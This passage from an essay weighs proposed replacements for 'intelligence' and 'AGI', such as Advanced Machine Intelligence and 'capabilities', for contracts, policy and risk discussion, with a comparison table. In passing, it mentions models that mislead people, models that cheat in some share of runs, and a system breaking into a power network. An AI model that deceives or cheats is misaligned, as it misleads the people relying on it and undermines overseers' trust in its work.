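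It is better to leave the contested word out of a contract. A clause could instead refer to a system that completes nine tenths of a named set of jobs, to a stated quality and below a stated price. Lawyers would still have details to dispute, but both companies would know roughly what they had signed. New terms in research papers would not clarify contracts that already use the old ones.

Some people benefit from leaving a term vague. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that, without a shared rule for deciding what counts as AGI, scientists, companies and regulators can each promote the threshold that suits them. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive has publicly questioned whether the term is useful, while the company keeps raising money by promising to build AGI. Investors could ask for a list of tasks to find out what they were paying for, but an entrepreneur has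 an obvious reason to prefer a term that sounds more ambitious.

Loose wording also causes trouble in public policy. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, warned that policies which treat AI as intelligent could harm citizens and companies, because AI systems had only imitated narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks. That claim was debatable in 2023 and is no longer true. A policy based on it would now underestimate the systems, though a policy based on the opposite assumption might have overestimated them then. Officials can recheck a rule as the systems change if it names an ability and a test for it, but not if it depends on whether AI is "actually" intelligent.

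### Comparing the substitutes

*Rigor in AI* (2025) sensibly proposes that technical terms should not carry meanings that mislead people about the thing they name. "Hallucination" meets this standard poorly, because hallucinating in the ordinary sense requires an ability to perceive, and researchers have also given the word several other meanings. The proposed replacements for "intelligence" and "AGI" vary a good deal in how well they meet the standard.

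LeCun has long preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI), which he discusses in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In another talk, reported by Columbia Engineering, he said of AGI, "I hate that term," again because people are specialised. The new name drops "general", but "advanced" sets no standard, since it will fit whatever machine is newest, and AMI is now also the name of LeCun's company.

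Goldfeder and colleagues' term "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is more informative, because it makes clear that a system must be able to learn tasks but need not do them all from the start. It does not specify which tasks are useful enough to count.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) uses the title term, which closely resembles Goldfeder and colleagues' term, for systems that do well on varied tasks without any hyperparameters set by people. Hyperparameters are choices that developers make for a system, such as the number of layers in a network or how far each training step changes its parameters. A program that needs no such choices but takes a thousand years of practice to learn a game would be highly adaptive in Kriuk's sense but hardly adaptable in Goldfeder and colleagues'. A program that learns the game in ten minutes, after engineers have spent a month adjusting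 its hyperparameters, would be the reverse. Anyone who reads both works could easily commit the jingle fallacy.

Kriuk presents the definition as deliberately precise, because people can count hyperparameters. But he also counts the choice of prompt template and network type, and it is unclear whether choosing a network type is one decision or many. He acknowledges that no system yet works without any such choices.

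Some safety researchers recommend talking about "capabilities" instead of "intelligence" when discussing danger. People associate intelligence with consciousness and human feelings, and may dismiss a warning because they doubt that machines have either, even though a system could break into a power company's network without feeling anything. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives another reason to focus on capabilities, predicting that the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. The best models of late 2026 are hardly mediocre elsewhere, but a defender still needs to know whether a system can break into networks, and gains little from knowing whether it counts as AGI.

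"Capabilities" also has drawbacks. Abilities often arrive together, and a model that is good at predicting how people will react can use that skill to help or mislead them. The word can wrongly suggest that developers choose each ability separately and could simply leave out deception. It also leaves out tendencies. Two models may be equally able to cheat, though one does so in 1% of runs and the other in half of them. Finally, it is unclear what counts as a single capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI, argues that evaluators rely on unstated assumptions about this. If a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly reworded version, one evaluator may say that it has the capability but uses it unreliably, and another may say that it never had the capability.

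| Substitute | Ambiguity it removes | Ambiguity it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-X | Which facet the speaker means | Facets that split again, and a poor fit for "behaviour" |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Whether "general" means human-level | How advanced, and at what |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Whether a system must do tasks or be able to learn them | Which tasks count as useful |
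| Artificial Adaptive Intelligence | Whether people had to tune the system | A second meaning for "adaptive" |
| Achievement and expertise, as distinct from intelligence | Whether a high score could come from practice | How new a task has to be |
| Emergent capability and emergent intelligence | Whether compact ideas account for success | How compact, and how widely reusable |
| Capabilities | Whether the speaker means consciousness or likeness to people | What counts as one capability, and what the system tends to do |

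"Capabilities" is the best of these terms for most discussions of risk, provided the speaker names the capability and adds how often the system misuses it. Intelligence-X is better for resolving an existing dispute, because people must specify which facet they mean but can keep the word they are arguing about. The two names built on "adaptive" and "adaptable" would be useful if only one of them existed. Advanced Machine Intelligence replaces the misleading word "general" with "advanced", which has no clear meaning here.

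The new names won't help much unless people use them, and the precedents are discouraging. The psychologist Donald Hebb distinguished Intelligence A from Intelligence B in 1949, but the experts whom Sternberg and Detterman surveyed in 1986 still had no common definition of intelligence. The word "superintelligence" has a similar problem. *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* argues for distinguishing systems moderately smarter than people from those overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity, but says that trying to force others to use a different word for the weaker kind "seems doomed".

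Even without a common vocabulary, writers can define their own terms. Krakauer and colleagues defined "emergent intelligence" before denying that language models had shown it, so a reader can work out what evidence would prove them wrong. Huang announced that AGI had arrived without defining the term, which he could have done in one more sentence.
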